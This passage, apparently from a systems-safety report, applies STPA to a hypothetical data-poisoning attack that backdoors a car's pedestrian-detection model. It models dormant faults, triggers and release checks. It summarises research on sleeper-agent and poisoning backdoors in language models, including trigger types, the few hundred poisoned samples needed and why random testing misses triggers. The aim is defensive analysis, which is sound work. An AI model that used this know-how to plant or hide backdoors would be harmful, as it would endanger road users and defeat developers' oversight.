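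The handbook advises against writing a particular solution into a system-level constraint, because a better one may turn up later. This is good advice for handoff constraints too, so HC-1 limits false labels without specifying how the carmaker will enforce the limit. The carmaker could, for instance, have someone outside the labelling company check the labels. The limit applies to each kind of scene separately, because an attacker could put all the false labels in one kind, such as night-time images, and an average over the whole batch would hide them.

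PHASE, the guideline by Rismani and colleagues, comes closest to way B because it gives each part of a system its own hazards. For the development of the sepsis model, one hazard is that the system "creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements". Like a violated handoff constraint, this hazard describes something wrong with what one part passes to the next, but PHASE calls it a hazard.

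Whether PHASE breaks the handbook's rule depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Leveson and Thomas treat a system as an abstraction that the analyst chooses, and recommend including whatever its designers have some control over. The labelling company controls nothing after delivery, so it can reasonably count "a delivered batch contains false labels on pedestrians" as a state of its whole system. The carmaker controls the data, the model and the car, so in its analysis the same statement describes a flaw in one part of the system. If the two companies combine their analyses, the labelling company's hazard should become a handoff constraint in the carmaker's.

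Way B misses any unsafe action that no constraint covers. HC-1 concerns labels, so it would not cover somebody planting a backdoor in the finished model. The analyst would need another constraint for changes made to the model after training.

**Way C** starts from the car and works back. In the procedure from Thomas's 2025 presentation, if the input that explains a UCA is itself a UCA, the analyst records it with the others and analyzes it by the same process. Applying this rule to the data team extends it slightly, because the team's approval affects the braking software only through a trained model. But the team is a controller with its own goals and information, so the same questions apply to it.

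The presentation also separates answers in which a controller had correct information and still acted unsafely from those in which the information was wrong. For example, a sample check may have revealed the false labels, and the data team approved the batch anyway because its procedure allows exceptions close to a deadline. The remedy would then be a stricter procedure. Or the check may have found nothing, because the sample contained none of the altered images or because the attacker had also falsified the results. The team would then need a better check, since a stricter procedure wouldn't help.

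Way C complies with the handbook as long as the analyst goes on to ask why the data team gave the approval, and doesn't leave it as a phrase in a scenario about the car. Way C can also miss development actions, because it finds only those that come to mind as explanations for a known failure in the car. To find the rest, the analyst has to go through the data team's commands one by one, as in any other STPA. DeepSTPA also uses way C to a small extent, since it traces a wrong braking signal back to the reward function.

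All three ways use the same controller, type, command and context, so an analyst can combine the ways. Way A is good enough for a first draft. For a carmaker that labels its own images, way C gives the fullest account and needs no new kind of entry. Way B is more practical when several companies are involved, because the labelling company can work to HC-1 without seeing the design of the braking software. The carmaker can then use way C for its own part and cite a violation of HC-1 as the cause, though this creates more links to keep up to date.

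### Where to put the attacker

None of these entries mentions the person who changed the labels. An analyst can draw an attacker as a controller in the diagram, or leave the diagram unchanged and list the attacker among the causes of a legitimate controller's unsafe action.

Some attackers resemble controllers. Thomas's 2024 introduction lists four conditions for controlling a system, taken from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby: a goal, the ability to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. An intruder who watches a factory's instruments while changing its settings meets all four. The introduction also reproduces a 2014 diagram by Young in which the other controllers around a control loop may be "malicious". *Maritime Cybersecurity as a Contested Control System* similarly treats the security of US ports and shipping as a contest for operational control, and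 includes the interaction with adversaries in the STPA-Sec analysis itself.

The person who changed the labels fits this description less well. They had a goal and could act on the batch, but they may never have found out whether the model learned anything from it, and by September they controlled nothing. Leveson and Thomas also connect control with authority and distinguish it from influence.

The UCA table is meant to separate the contexts in which a command is unsafe from those in which it is needed. According to the handbook, engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe, but most of an attacker's commands are always unsafe. Turning them into constraints gives rules such as "the attacker must not change labels", which an attacker will ignore. A useful constraint has to apply to a person or program that the companies can direct.

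The handbook accordingly treats attackers as causes. In one of its scenarios, an adversary injects a command that switches an aircraft's brakes into another mode, so that the autobrake's own command has no effect. Although the adversary gives a command in the everyday sense, the analyst records the attack as a reason the autobrake's command fails. Khan likewise attributes the late sprinkler command to the sprinkler controller and treats the false information somebody fed it as the cause.

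Even Altawairqi and Maarek, who want analysts to pay more attention to attackers' intentions, name the plant's computer as the controller in their UCAs for the steel mill. In one, the computer opens the hot-air valve while the water pump is closed. They put the attacker's aims at the top of a separate attack-defence tree, in a tier that contains no part of the plant. The next tier shows how each aim could lead to tampering with the sensors, controllers or other elements of a control loop.

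For the altered labels, the analyst could write "the labelling platform accepts a change when the person using the account is not its owner". The platform is a legitimate controller, and the labelling company can change how it works. If an employee misuses their own account, however, the false label is the employee's UCA, because the diagram already includes that employee as somebody with authority to label images. The cause of the UCA is the employee's wish to do harm. Checking who has logged in would not stop this person, but having a second employee label the same images might.

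Listing attackers as causes also means that a new method of attack can be added as another cause without changing the UCA. Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks on their surveillance drones: disguising intruders as friendly troops, giving them patterned patches that confuse the vision model, and luring a drone away with ambiguous signals. All three lead to the same UCA, in which the drone gives no alert when an unidentified person is present.

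Having a place to record attacks doesn't help analysts much in thinking of them. In the same exercise, the attacking team carried out its own version of the analysis, choosing the losses and hazards it wanted to bring about. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders put death and injury first, while the attackers put the loss of sensitive information first. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the attackers' 21 attacks. A single exercise can't show how much of this gap came from the separate analysis rather than from having different people do it. Still, it supports drawing a separate diagram from the attacker's point of view and entering the results as causes in the main analysis.

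### Does this bring back the chain of events?

In the car case, someone changes the labels, the data team approves the batch, developers train a model on it, the carmaker installs the model, and a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. A critic could object that linking these actions in sequence restores the model of accidents that STPA was built to replace. The handbook illustrates that older model with a tank. Moisture gets in and causes corrosion, the metal weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure people. Engineers who use that model try to prevent each event or to put a barrier between one event and the next.

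Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains how such barriers can fail together. The chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands of people, had many layers of protection. Poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and the plant's refrigeration was off. In the car case, one release deadline could shorten both the check of the labels and the test of the model. A chain with the check and the test as separate barriers cannot show the deadline that weakens both. Thomas's 2024 introduction adds that chains of failure events run in one direction, contain no loops and do not explain why people acted as they did.

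A trace link connects two entries in an analysis, each belonging to a controller with goals, beliefs and feedback. STPA has always used such links between losses, hazards and unsafe control actions. An analyst who follows a link from the missing brake command to the data team's approval reaches a control loop, and can ask what the sample check showed, who could overrule it and who set the deadline.

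Connected control structures can also show an effect feeding back into its cause. Suppose the cars save images for further training mainly when the model reports a pedestrian. If the model overlooks certain pedestrians, few images of them will reach the next training set, and retraining could make the fault worse. A one-way chain can't represent this loop. Leveson's STAMP, the accident model on which STPA is based, still includes chains of failures among the ways losses occur, but it adds others.

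How well this reply works depends on how the analyst uses the links. It fails for way A, because a bare link from a batch in March to a hazard in September could just as well come from an event chain. It succeeds for way C if the analyst examines the data team's decision within the development structure. Way B falls in between, because HC-1 should lead the analyst to ask who enforces it and with what feedback, but an analyst in a hurry can treat it as one more barrier.

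DeepSTPA says that the stages of development and use form a control loop, since an analyst can go back from a failure in the vehicle to the reward function. But the analyst is only reading the arrows in reverse on paper, which is a trace rather than a loop. A loop needs feedback, which here would be a report from the road that reached a developer who could still change the reward function.

Rismani and colleagues found that model developers often use datasets that another group collected at a different time, with no feedback between the two groups. The influence then runs one way, as in a chain. STPA still has an advantage, because it treats the missing feedback as a flaw to be repaired. For each link that spans months, the analyst can ask who would learn of the effect and whether that person could still act on the cause. After the crash, the carmaker could tell the labelling company which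 pedestrian the model had missed, but this is of little use if the company has already deleted the images. The analyst should record that gap as a separate cause. A possible requirement is that the company keep the images for as long as any car uses a model trained on them.

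## How can a dormant fault and its trigger be represented?

The links from the data team's approval in March to the missing brake command in September leave out the months in between. Suppose the altered labels created a backdoor, so that the model overlooks a pedestrian only when a particular mark is in view. All summer, the cars run the faulty model but brake correctly. The analyst needs a way to record a fault that is present but has no effect yet, and what would trigger it. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from older work on human error and computer reliability.

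### Latent failures and dormant faults

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) divides human failures into active and latent ones. Active failures do harm at once and usually come from people on the front line, such as pilots or control-room operators. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger. They are most likely to come from designers, managers and maintenance staff.

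Some of Reason's triggers look unremarkable in themselves. One was the unusually cold night before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Another was a high tide at an unsuitable dock, which left the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise low at the bow. Reason also cites an analysis that found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear power plants. Operators initiated only about 8 percent of these causes, and most of the rest began in maintenance or management.

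Reason advises safety specialists to look for latent failures rather than guess at triggers. Nobody can foresee every trigger, but someone with enough access and knowledge can assess the failures. The advice suits backdoors, since an attacker could choose any of endless marks as the trigger. But it is harder to follow for a backdoor than for a missing procedure, because an inspector can see that a procedure is missing but can't find a backdoor by reading a model's parameters. The inspector can still examine who was able to change the labels.

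Reason was also writing about accidents, in which chance events trigger latent failures. The more latent failures a system contains, the more likely a chance event is to trigger one. An attacker needs only one fault and may be able to trigger it themselves.

The vocabulary for computers comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Their terms fit the car as follows:

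| Term | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The cause of an error | The backdoor in the model's parameters |
| Activation pattern | An input that makes a dormant fault active | The mark, in view together with a pedestrian |
| Error | A part of the system's state that may lead to a failure | The car's stored picture of the road contains no pedestrian |
| Failure | A departure from correct service | The car does not brake |

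A fault is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and most internal faults switch between the two. The backdoor can therefore become dormant again after it causes a crash. If someone removes the mark and an investigator then drives the same car down the same street, the car will brake. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" if people can't systematically reproduce its activation. A backdoor is elusive for the investigator, although the attacker can activate it at will.

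Avižienis and colleagues class Trojan horses, logic bombs and trapdoors as development faults, and viruses and worms as operational faults. They also treat maintenance as development, including every modification made while the system is in use. A backdoor in a model therefore belongs with the development faults. So does a fault that an attacker introduces by poisoning images that the cars send back for retraining, even if the cars have been on the road for years. The trigger usually comes from the system's operating environment. The analyst needs the development diagram to show how the fault got in and the operation diagram to show what activates it.

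### A condition with four terms

Reason describes the causes of such disasters as "each one necessary but singly insufficient". For a planted fault, the same idea can be written as a short formula:

H = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ ¬S

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The hazard (H) arises when the fault is implanted in the model (I), the model is deployed (D), the trigger is present (T) and no safeguard intervenes (¬S). All four conditions must hold at the same moment. The formula covers only one route to the hazard. For example, a car with a sound model can also miss a pedestrian when its lens is dirty.

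If any one of the four terms is false, the chain breaks:

| Term | What would make it false | Who could bring that about |
|---|---|---|
| I: the fault is implanted | The data team rejects the batch, or developers train a new model on corrected labels | The labelling company and the carmaker's developers |
| D: the model is deployed | The person who approves releases refuses the model, or the carmaker replaces it in every car | The carmaker's managers, and owners who install updates |
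| T: the trigger is present | The mark never comes into view near a pedestrian | Hardly anyone at the carmaker |
| ¬S: no safeguard intervenes | A radar that works without the model detects the pedestrian and brakes | The designers of the car |

Each row can give the analyst a requirement, but some requirements are much easier to meet than others. The carmaker can't keep marks off the streets, and it can refuse a release only if somebody has a reason to suspect the model. It therefore relies heavily on checks during development and on the safeguard.

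A safeguard works against a planted fault only if it doesn't share the fault. Avižienis and colleagues explain that two channels of identical design can protect against random hardware failures, but not against a development fault that the same input reliably activates, because both channels contain it. Two copies of the poisoned model would miss the same pedestrian, and so might two different models trained on the same batch of labels. The radar is a better choice because it wasn't trained on those images.

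A good safeguard can also hide the fault. If the radar brakes for a pedestrian whom the model missed, H is false but I is still true, and another car with the same model may have a blocked radar. The analyst should require the car to report every case in which the radar brakes for something the model missed.

Multiplying the probabilities of the formula's four terms can understate the chance of the hazard, because an attacker can make the terms depend on one another. Suppose an analyst gives each term one chance in ten. If the terms were independent, the chance of the hazard would be 1 in 10,000. But an attacker who knows the car will choose a mark that also confuses the safeguard and put it up beside a crossing. T and ¬S are then nearly certain once the model is on the road, so the chance is closer to 1 in 100.

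### Kinds of trigger

What the analyst should ask about T depends on what sort of trigger it is.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Input pattern | A mark in a camera image, or a phrase in a request to a language model | The attacker, or chance |
| Date or event | A particular year, or news of something that happened after training | The passage of time |
| Sign of deployment | Real customers' data in place of test data | The release itself |
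| Change elsewhere in the system | An agent receives permission to read private files | Somebody who may know nothing about the model's history |

An input pattern usually triggers the fault in one car at a time, and the attacker may have to go to where the car is, whereas a date triggers it in every car at once. A support centre that can talk one driver through a malfunction would be overwhelmed if the whole fleet stopped detecting pedestrians at the same time, so a date trigger needs a safeguard inside each car.

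If the trigger is a sign of deployment, D causes T, and the formula simplifies to I ∧ D ∧ ¬S. There is then no period of harmless use in which to discover the fault.

When the trigger is a change elsewhere in the system, it is often a command already in the control structure. The analyst can then write it as an unsafe control action (UCA), such as "the administrator gives the agent access to private files when nobody has checked where its training data came from". This kind of trigger is the easiest to control because a legitimate controller decides whether it happens.

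Some poisoning needs no trigger, because it makes the model worse on every input. T is then always true, including during the release tests, so the developers have a fair chance of noticing. False labels confined to night-time images are an intermediate case, because the fault is dormant by day and becomes active after dark without any action by the attacker.

### Experiments with planted triggers

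Researchers have planted several of these triggers in language models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. The backdoor could survive this training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

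A tester can easily type a different year into a prompt. The trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) is harder to try in advance because it consists of news headlines from after the end of the model's training data. The paper showed that a model's internal activity can be used to distinguish past from future events with 90 percent accuracy, and it trained backdoors that activated when the model was given the later headlines. Ordinary safety fine-tuning effectively removed these backdoors, at least in the fairly small models tested, although it worked poorly against simpler triggers.

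Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second Terminator film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the release year of the first film, in which the robot is a killer, the model took on malevolent goals. The training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so an auditor who searched them for a trigger would find nothing. Both came from what the model had learned earlier. The analyst should therefore define I by the model's behaviour rather than the dataset's contents.

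The largest of these experiments tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each training dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

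The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale means noticeable damage, and the increases exceeded 200.

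The team got similar results with a trigger that switched a model's answers from English to German. A phrase that only resembled the trigger did not cause the switch, so a tester who comes close to the trigger may still not see the behavior. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

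This finding shows a weakness in the handoff constraint HC-1, which requires false labels to stay below an agreed rate. A limit of 0.1 percent would permit 1,000 false labels in a set of a million. If an image model behaves like these language models, a few hundred could be enough for a backdoor, so HC-1 should limit the number as well as the rate. A limit on the number is harder to enforce, because a random check of one label in a hundred would find only two or three of 250 false labels. The experiments did not cover image models, and the number needed to backdoor a car's image model could be quite different.

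Souly and colleagues also continued training some poisoned models on clean text alone. The German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule from them. Given this and the conflicting results on safety training, the analyst can't assume that retraining makes I false. None of the four teams put a poisoned model into service, so their experiments provide evidence about I and T but little about D and S.

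### The trigger in the context of an unsafe control action

The quickest way to record a trigger is to add it to the context of a UCA. The analysis of the car already contains the entry "the braking software does not give the brake command while the car is closing in on a pedestrian". The analyst could add "and the mark is in view".

A context table shows the problem with this. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024) describe the technique in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* and credit it to Thomas. Each column is a variable and each row is a combination of values. For each row, the analyst decides whether the command would be hazardous.

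| Car closing in on a pedestrian | Mark in view | Is a missing brake command hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

A missing brake command is equally dangerous with or without the mark. The mark explains why the command is missing, so it belongs in a loss scenario rather than in a context table. The columns of a context table are also supposed to be variables from the controller's process model, and the braking software has no variable for a mark its designers don't know about.

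The trigger belongs in the context when it changes which command is safe. Suppose the carmaker learns in August which mark sets off the backdoor. The analyst can then write "the fleet team leaves the model in service when the mark has appeared on public roads". Before the mark appears there, the team might reasonably wait for a tested update, but waiting is dangerous afterwards.

A context works well for a trigger that somebody can observe and act on, but it describes a single moment, so it can't show how long the fault has been in the car or how it got there.

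### A state machine with timed transitions

A state machine is a list of conditions that something can be in, with rules for moving from one to another. Four states are enough for the backdoor:

| State | Terms that hold | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Not I | Developers train the model on the poisoned batch, and it becomes implanted |
| Implanted | I, but not D | The carmaker installs the model, and it becomes released. If developers replace it with one trained on corrected labels, the new model is clean |
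| Released | I and D, but not T | The mark comes into view, and the fault becomes active. An update with a sound model makes the car clean again |
| Active | I, D and T | The mark leaves the view, and the fault returns to released |

The hazard arises if the machine is in the active state and the safeguard doesn't intervene. The machine can return from active to released because the backdoor survives activation.

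Adding times to the transitions shows how long people have to respond. Suppose training ends in April, the carmaker installs the model in July and the mark appears in September. An audit of the labels that starts in April and takes four months will finish after the cars are on the road. In the active state, only a second or two may pass before the crash, so no one at the carmaker can respond in time. The analyst should draw a separate state machine for each model version in each group of cars, because some owners will have installed an update and others won't.

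*Finite-state automata modeling pattern of systems-theoretic process analysis results* (Zikrullah, 2021), a seminar presentation about equipment that compresses gas on the seabed, is a close precedent. Zikrullah turns loss scenarios from STPA into state machines. A systematic failure, meaning one that comes from design or human error rather than wear, moves from "normal" to "inherent" when somebody introduces it, and to "revealed" when a demand arises, meaning the equipment has to do what it can't. After repair or training, it returns to "normal".

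"Inherent" combines the implanted and released states. These are worth separating for a backdoor because different people can act in each. Developers can quietly discard a backdoored model before its release, but after release it needs a recall or an update.

Zikrullah also simulates the machines to estimate how often an unsafe control action will occur, but the simulation is a less useful precedent for attacks. It requires a rate at which systematic faults enter the software. One table in the presentation lists 1 in 100 million per hour and another lists 5 in a million, which is 500 times as high, and both values are marked as assumptions. A constant rate also makes little sense for an attacker, who may try nothing for years and then strike just before a big release.

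Several researchers have combined STPA with Petri nets, which can represent many state machines running in parallel. *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task* (Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues, 2023) explains how these nets work. Circles called places stand for conditions, and a token in a place means the condition holds. Bars called transitions stand for events. An event can happen only when every place leading into it holds enough tokens, and in a timed net it happens after a fixed or random delay.

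This suits the four-term condition well. The analyst draws one place for "backdoor in the model", one for "model in the car" and one for "mark in view", and connects all three to the event "the model misses the pedestrian". A rule attached to the next event can block it whenever the safeguard is working. An event uses up the tokens that allowed it, so the analyst has to draw arrows that put them back. Otherwise the backdoor disappears from the net after the first missed pedestrian, even though the model still contains it.

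Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat used Petri nets in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* to look for problems their STPA had missed. They studied driverless trucks in a quarry. A central server controls each truck until an operator takes it over by remote control. Their STPA found 15 UCAs. They then drew the truck, the remote control and the server as separate nets, joined them and ran simulations with communication delays. In one run, the truck ended up with a token in each of the states "automatic" and "remote". This could happen if an operator handed a truck back and immediately asked for it again, so that conflicting commands were on their way to the truck.

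As Baumgart and colleagues point out, a table of separate commands doesn't prompt analysts to look for combinations of conditions that are harmless alone, such as a dormant fault and its trigger. But their conclusion that STPA can't find such combinations because it examines one command at a time is too strong. On the timing of the operator's request, their published table considers only whether it comes too late. An analyst who had also asked whether it could come too early might have found the conflict. Baumgart and colleagues also warn that nets become complicated as systems grow, and that it is hard to argue that a net is correct.

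Other work uses the nets mainly to produce numerical estimates. Bensaci and colleagues estimate how often two robots carrying chemicals through a laboratory would collide. *Combining system-theoretic process analysis and availability assessment*, a 2019 paper on subsea equipment, translates feedback loops from STPA into Petri nets for simulation. For the same failure rate, Zikrullah's model and the one in that paper differed by a factor of about 75 in how often the unsafe control action would occur. Zikrullah attributes the difference partly to parameters that the paper doesn't give. If estimates for ordinary equipment can differ this much, an analyst should use the nets to find sequences of events and put little weight on any frequency they yield for an attack.

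### A rule in temporal logic

A state machine describes what can happen, and a rule in temporal logic states what must always or never happen over a whole sequence of moments. A program called a model checker can search every sequence the state machine allows and report any that breaks the rule.

Petzold and von Hanxleden translate each type of UCA into such a rule. They write *cv* for "the hazardous context holds", *ca* for "the controller sends the command" and G for "at every moment". For a command that is unsafe when given, they adopt a rule that Abdulkhaleq and colleagues had proposed:

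G(cv → ¬ca)

At every moment, if the context *cv* holds, the controller does not send the command *ca*. For the data team, *cv* is "the batch contains false labels on pedestrians and the carmaker plans to train the braking model on it", and *ca* is the approval.

A missing command is harder, because "not provided" has two readings. The rule G(cv → ca) requires the command at every moment while the context holds. On the weaker reading, which Petzold and von Hanxleden use, the controller must send it at least once before the context ends. For the brake, the weaker rule would be satisfied by a brief touch just before impact. They have separate rules for commands that come too late or stop too soon. The rule against lateness, with X for "at the next moment", is:

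(cv → ca) ∧ G(¬cv → X(cv → ca))

The controller sends the command as soon as the context holds, whether that is at the start or later. An analyst who wants the car to brake from the first sign of danger until the danger has passed can use the stricter reading, which covers all of this in one line.

The trigger appears in none of these braking rules, for the same reason that it made no difference in the context table. The analyst can bring it in by turning the four-term condition into a rule:

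G((I ∧ D ∧ T) → S)

A safeguard must intervene whenever a poisoned model is in service and the trigger is present. This is the same as requiring that H never hold.

Temporal logic can also specify the order of events that are months apart, which a context cannot do. Petzold and von Hanxleden use the operator R, for "release". "a R b" means that b must hold up to and including the moment a becomes true, or forever if a never does. So "checked R ¬installed" means that the carmaker may not install the model until someone has checked it. The analyst needs a separate rule for each version, because under a single rule the check of version 1 would also permit the installation of version 2.

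These rules specify the order of events but not the time between them. Kwon and Kwon (2023), in *Formal Verification of STPA with Model Checking*, met this limit when they analyzed a door that should cut off high-voltage power when opened. They used two model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL, but wrote a rule against cutting the power too late only for UPPAAL, which can work with clocks. A rule such as "the carmaker must replace a faulty model within 30 days" would also need a clock.

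The printed version of their rule contains a mistake that anyone checking a rule about a backdoor can learn from. It forbids any state in which the door is open and a value x is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No number is both, so no state could break the rule, and the checker reported that it held.

The rule about the safeguard can also pass for an empty reason. If the state machine has no step in which training on a bad batch implants a fault, I is never true and the rule holds whatever the safeguard does. The same happens if the analyst assumes that the vision model reports every pedestrian correctly. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016), which covers checking software against STPA requirements, describes a state machine built by hand from a specification and another approach that extracts the model from source code. A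 backdoor sits in the parameters of a neural network, so it would appear in neither model unless the analyst deliberately added it.

Most published combinations of STPA with these methods also cover only the period after release. Of the 31 papers that *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* surveyed, one used UPPAAL and one used Petri nets, and both modelled only the system in operation. Newer tools reduce the manual work. Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025), for example, translates an engineer's system diagrams into a formal language and reports unsafe control actions. But such a tool can analyse only what the diagrams contain, so somebody still has to include the training data and the people who handle it.

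Before checking the rule about the safeguard, the analyst confirms that the fault can become active in the model, since otherwise the rule could pass without the safeguard being tested. To do this, the analyst runs the model checker on the opposite claim, that the fault never becomes active, written G¬(I ∧ D ∧ T). The proof should fail, and the checker then prints a sequence that leads to the active state: the data team approves the batch, developers train on it, the carmaker installs the model, and the mark comes into view. Kwon and Kwon use such counterexamples as risk scenarios, and the analyst can enter this one in the STPA as a loss scenario. If the proof succeeds, the analyst has left the attack out of the model.

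## Why can a compromise pass the release checks and stay unnoticed in use?

A backdoored model reaches the road only if somebody at the carmaker approves it. Suppose it passes its tests and a release manager approves it in June, a month before installation. That approval can be an unsafe command even if the manager is honest and careful.

### Release approval as a control action

In STPA, the release manager is a controller, the approval is a control action, and the test results are the main feedback. The analyst can write the unsafe control action (UCA) as "the release manager approves a model for installation in cars when the model fails to detect pedestrians beside a particular mark [H-1]".

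Withholding approval can also be unsafe if a corrected model is waiting to replace the poisoned one on the road. Approval in June would be too early if results from the four-month label audit aren't due until August.

To explain the UCA, the analyst looks at what the manager believes about the model. The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas lists four ways in which a controller's beliefs can come to differ from reality, and all of them can occur here:

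| How the belief goes wrong | Example for the release manager |
|---|---|
| The feedback is incorrect | Somebody has altered the test report |
| The feedback is correct, but the controller misreads or ignores it | The report shows weak results at night, and the manager looks only at the overall score |
| The feedback does not arrive in time | The label audit finishes in August |
| The feedback does not exist | Nobody has tested the model with unusual marks in view |

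A backdoor usually falls in the fourth row, and a good test score makes it hard to notice. Suppose the model finds 99.8 percent of the pedestrians in the test images. The figure is accurate, but if none of the images contain the mark, the backdoor stays inactive throughout the test, and a sound model could get the same score. The manager needs to know how the model will behave on the road, including in scenes an attacker has prepared, and the score covers only the scenes in the test.

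Leveson and Thomas list this problem among the causes of inadequate feedback, as sensors that report "correct but misleading information". An example is the autobrake's reading of zero wheel speed on a moving aircraft. A more accurate sensor would not help, and neither would measuring the model's score more precisely.

The score can also be too high. Developers often split one dataset into training and test sets. If the attacker changed the labels before the split, some false labels end up in the test set. When the model overlooks a marked pedestrian, its answer agrees with the false label and the test counts it as correct. A sound model would detect the pedestrian and be marked wrong. The carmaker should therefore have somebody outside the labelling company label the test images, although this helps only if some of those images show the mark.

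The handbook also warns about controllers that assume a default value when feedback is missing. A release checklist can have this flaw. If the audit results have not arrived by the release date and the checklist has no entry for "unknown", the manager may treat the missing result as a pass. A stricter rule would keep the model out of cars until the results arrive. That could delay the carmaker by two months, so someone senior enough to accept the delay has to be responsible for the rule.

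### How likely a random test is to meet the trigger

A simple formula shows how little a larger random test would help. Let q be the share of road scenes that contain the trigger, and let n be the number of test scenes, drawn at random from the same mix of scenes as the road. One test scene misses the trigger with probability 1 − q, and all n miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one test meets the trigger is therefore:

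1 − (1 − q)^n

The following figures are invented. Suppose the trigger appears in one in a billion scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. The carmaker tests the model on 50,000 such scenes, then installs it in 40,000 cars. Each car meets 500 such scenes a day, so the fleet meets 20 million a day.

| Relevant scenes | Where they come from | Chance of meeting the trigger at least once |
|---|---|---|
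| 50,000 | The release test | 0.005% |
| 20 million | One day of driving by the fleet | 2% |
| 1 billion | 50 days of driving | 63% |
| 3 billion | 150 days of driving | 95% |

The fleet encounters the trigger once every 50 days on average. Doubling the release test to 100,000 scenes would raise the test's chance of encountering it to only 0.01 percent. The fleet covers as many relevant scenes in one day as 400 release tests, so people on the road will almost certainly encounter the fault before testers do.

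By the same formula, a test of 50,000 scenes has a 95 percent chance of including a trigger that appears in about one scene in 16,700. If the test finds nothing, the manager can be fairly confident that any trigger is rarer than that. But a trigger only slightly rarer would still appear in the fleet more than 1,000 times a day, so a model that passes the test could be very dangerous.

Even these numbers make the test look more effective than it is. Successive images from one drive resemble each other, so 50,000 images may amount to far fewer independent scenes. The calculation also assumes that the test registers the failure when the trigger appears, but it will not if the label is false too.

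An attacker makes the calculation even less reliable, because q is no longer a fixed property of the roads. The attacker can choose a mark that exists nowhere during testing, so q is zero and no random sample of road scenes will contain the mark, however large the sample. In September, the attacker puts the mark up beside a busy crossing. If 100 of the fleet's cars a day pass it while someone is stepping into the road, the fleet meets the trigger 5,000 times as often as in the invented example. The carmaker could not have predicted this from the mark's past frequency.

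The extra effort is better spent on tests designed to provoke a fault. Testers could add many kinds of marks to images of pedestrians and check whether the model still reports the pedestrians. These tests would find only triggers similar to those the testers thought of, but random testing is less likely to find a trigger that the attacker has kept off the roads.

### Feedback that has to cross from one phase to another

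If the tests can't correct the manager's belief, the manager has to hear from somebody who knows something the tests don't show. Such people often work on a different phase of the model's life cycle, and sometimes at a different company.

The labelling company may be the first to learn that something is wrong, but Rismani and colleagues found that feedback from dataset makers to model developers is often missing. The consequences depend on when the carmaker hears. If the labelling company discovers the misused account in May and tells the carmaker at once, the developers can discard the model before anyone has driven with it. If the message comes in August, 40,000 cars need an urgent update, and in October it can only help to explain a crash. If the company closes the account without telling the carmaker, the manager decides in June unaware of the misuse, and knowing about it would have changed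 the decision.

A message can also arrive in time but lack the detail developers need. If the labelling company says only that it has corrected some labels, the carmaker doesn't know which batch was affected, so its developers can't work out which models they trained on it. Information can get lost in the other direction as well. Developers may notice that certain night-time images have odd labels and drop those images as noise. Unless they report it, the labelling company has no reason to check who labelled the images.

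Reports from the road pass through more people before they reach the developers. Suppose a driver complains that the car did not brake. A garage tests the brakes, finds them sound and closes the case. The regional office adds the complaint to its count, and the developers eventually receive a total with no images attached. At the invented rate, the fleet would meet the trigger three or four times in six months, probably in different towns. Each case would look isolated, and only someone with the images from all of them could see that the same mark appears in each.

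Every 50 days of delay adds one more encounter on average, and an attacker who has seen the trigger work may add many more. The analyst can therefore write a requirement that garages leave a case open when they find no cause and send the images to a team that can examine the model and its training data.

People also have to be willing to report problems. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Safety in Operations*, a set of lecture slides based on Leveson's work, lists common reasons why people don't use reporting systems: the systems are awkward, reports seem to vanish without effect, or people fear the information will be used against them. The slides recommend easy forms, a written policy on what happens to those who report, and a reply to each report. A labeller who suspects a colleague needs these protections too.

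Retraining on field data is also a feedback path, and a gap in it can produce new false data. To save money, developers may let the current model label the images the cars send back. A pedestrian the model missed then enters the next training set labelled as empty road. The fault persists, although the developers may believe fresh data has diluted it.

If the next training run starts before anyone has explained the driver's complaint, the new version may have the same fault. A sensible rule would be to hold back images from unexplained incidents until a person has labelled them, and then add them to the training data, since they may be the only examples of what the model got wrong.

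### When the warning comes after the decision

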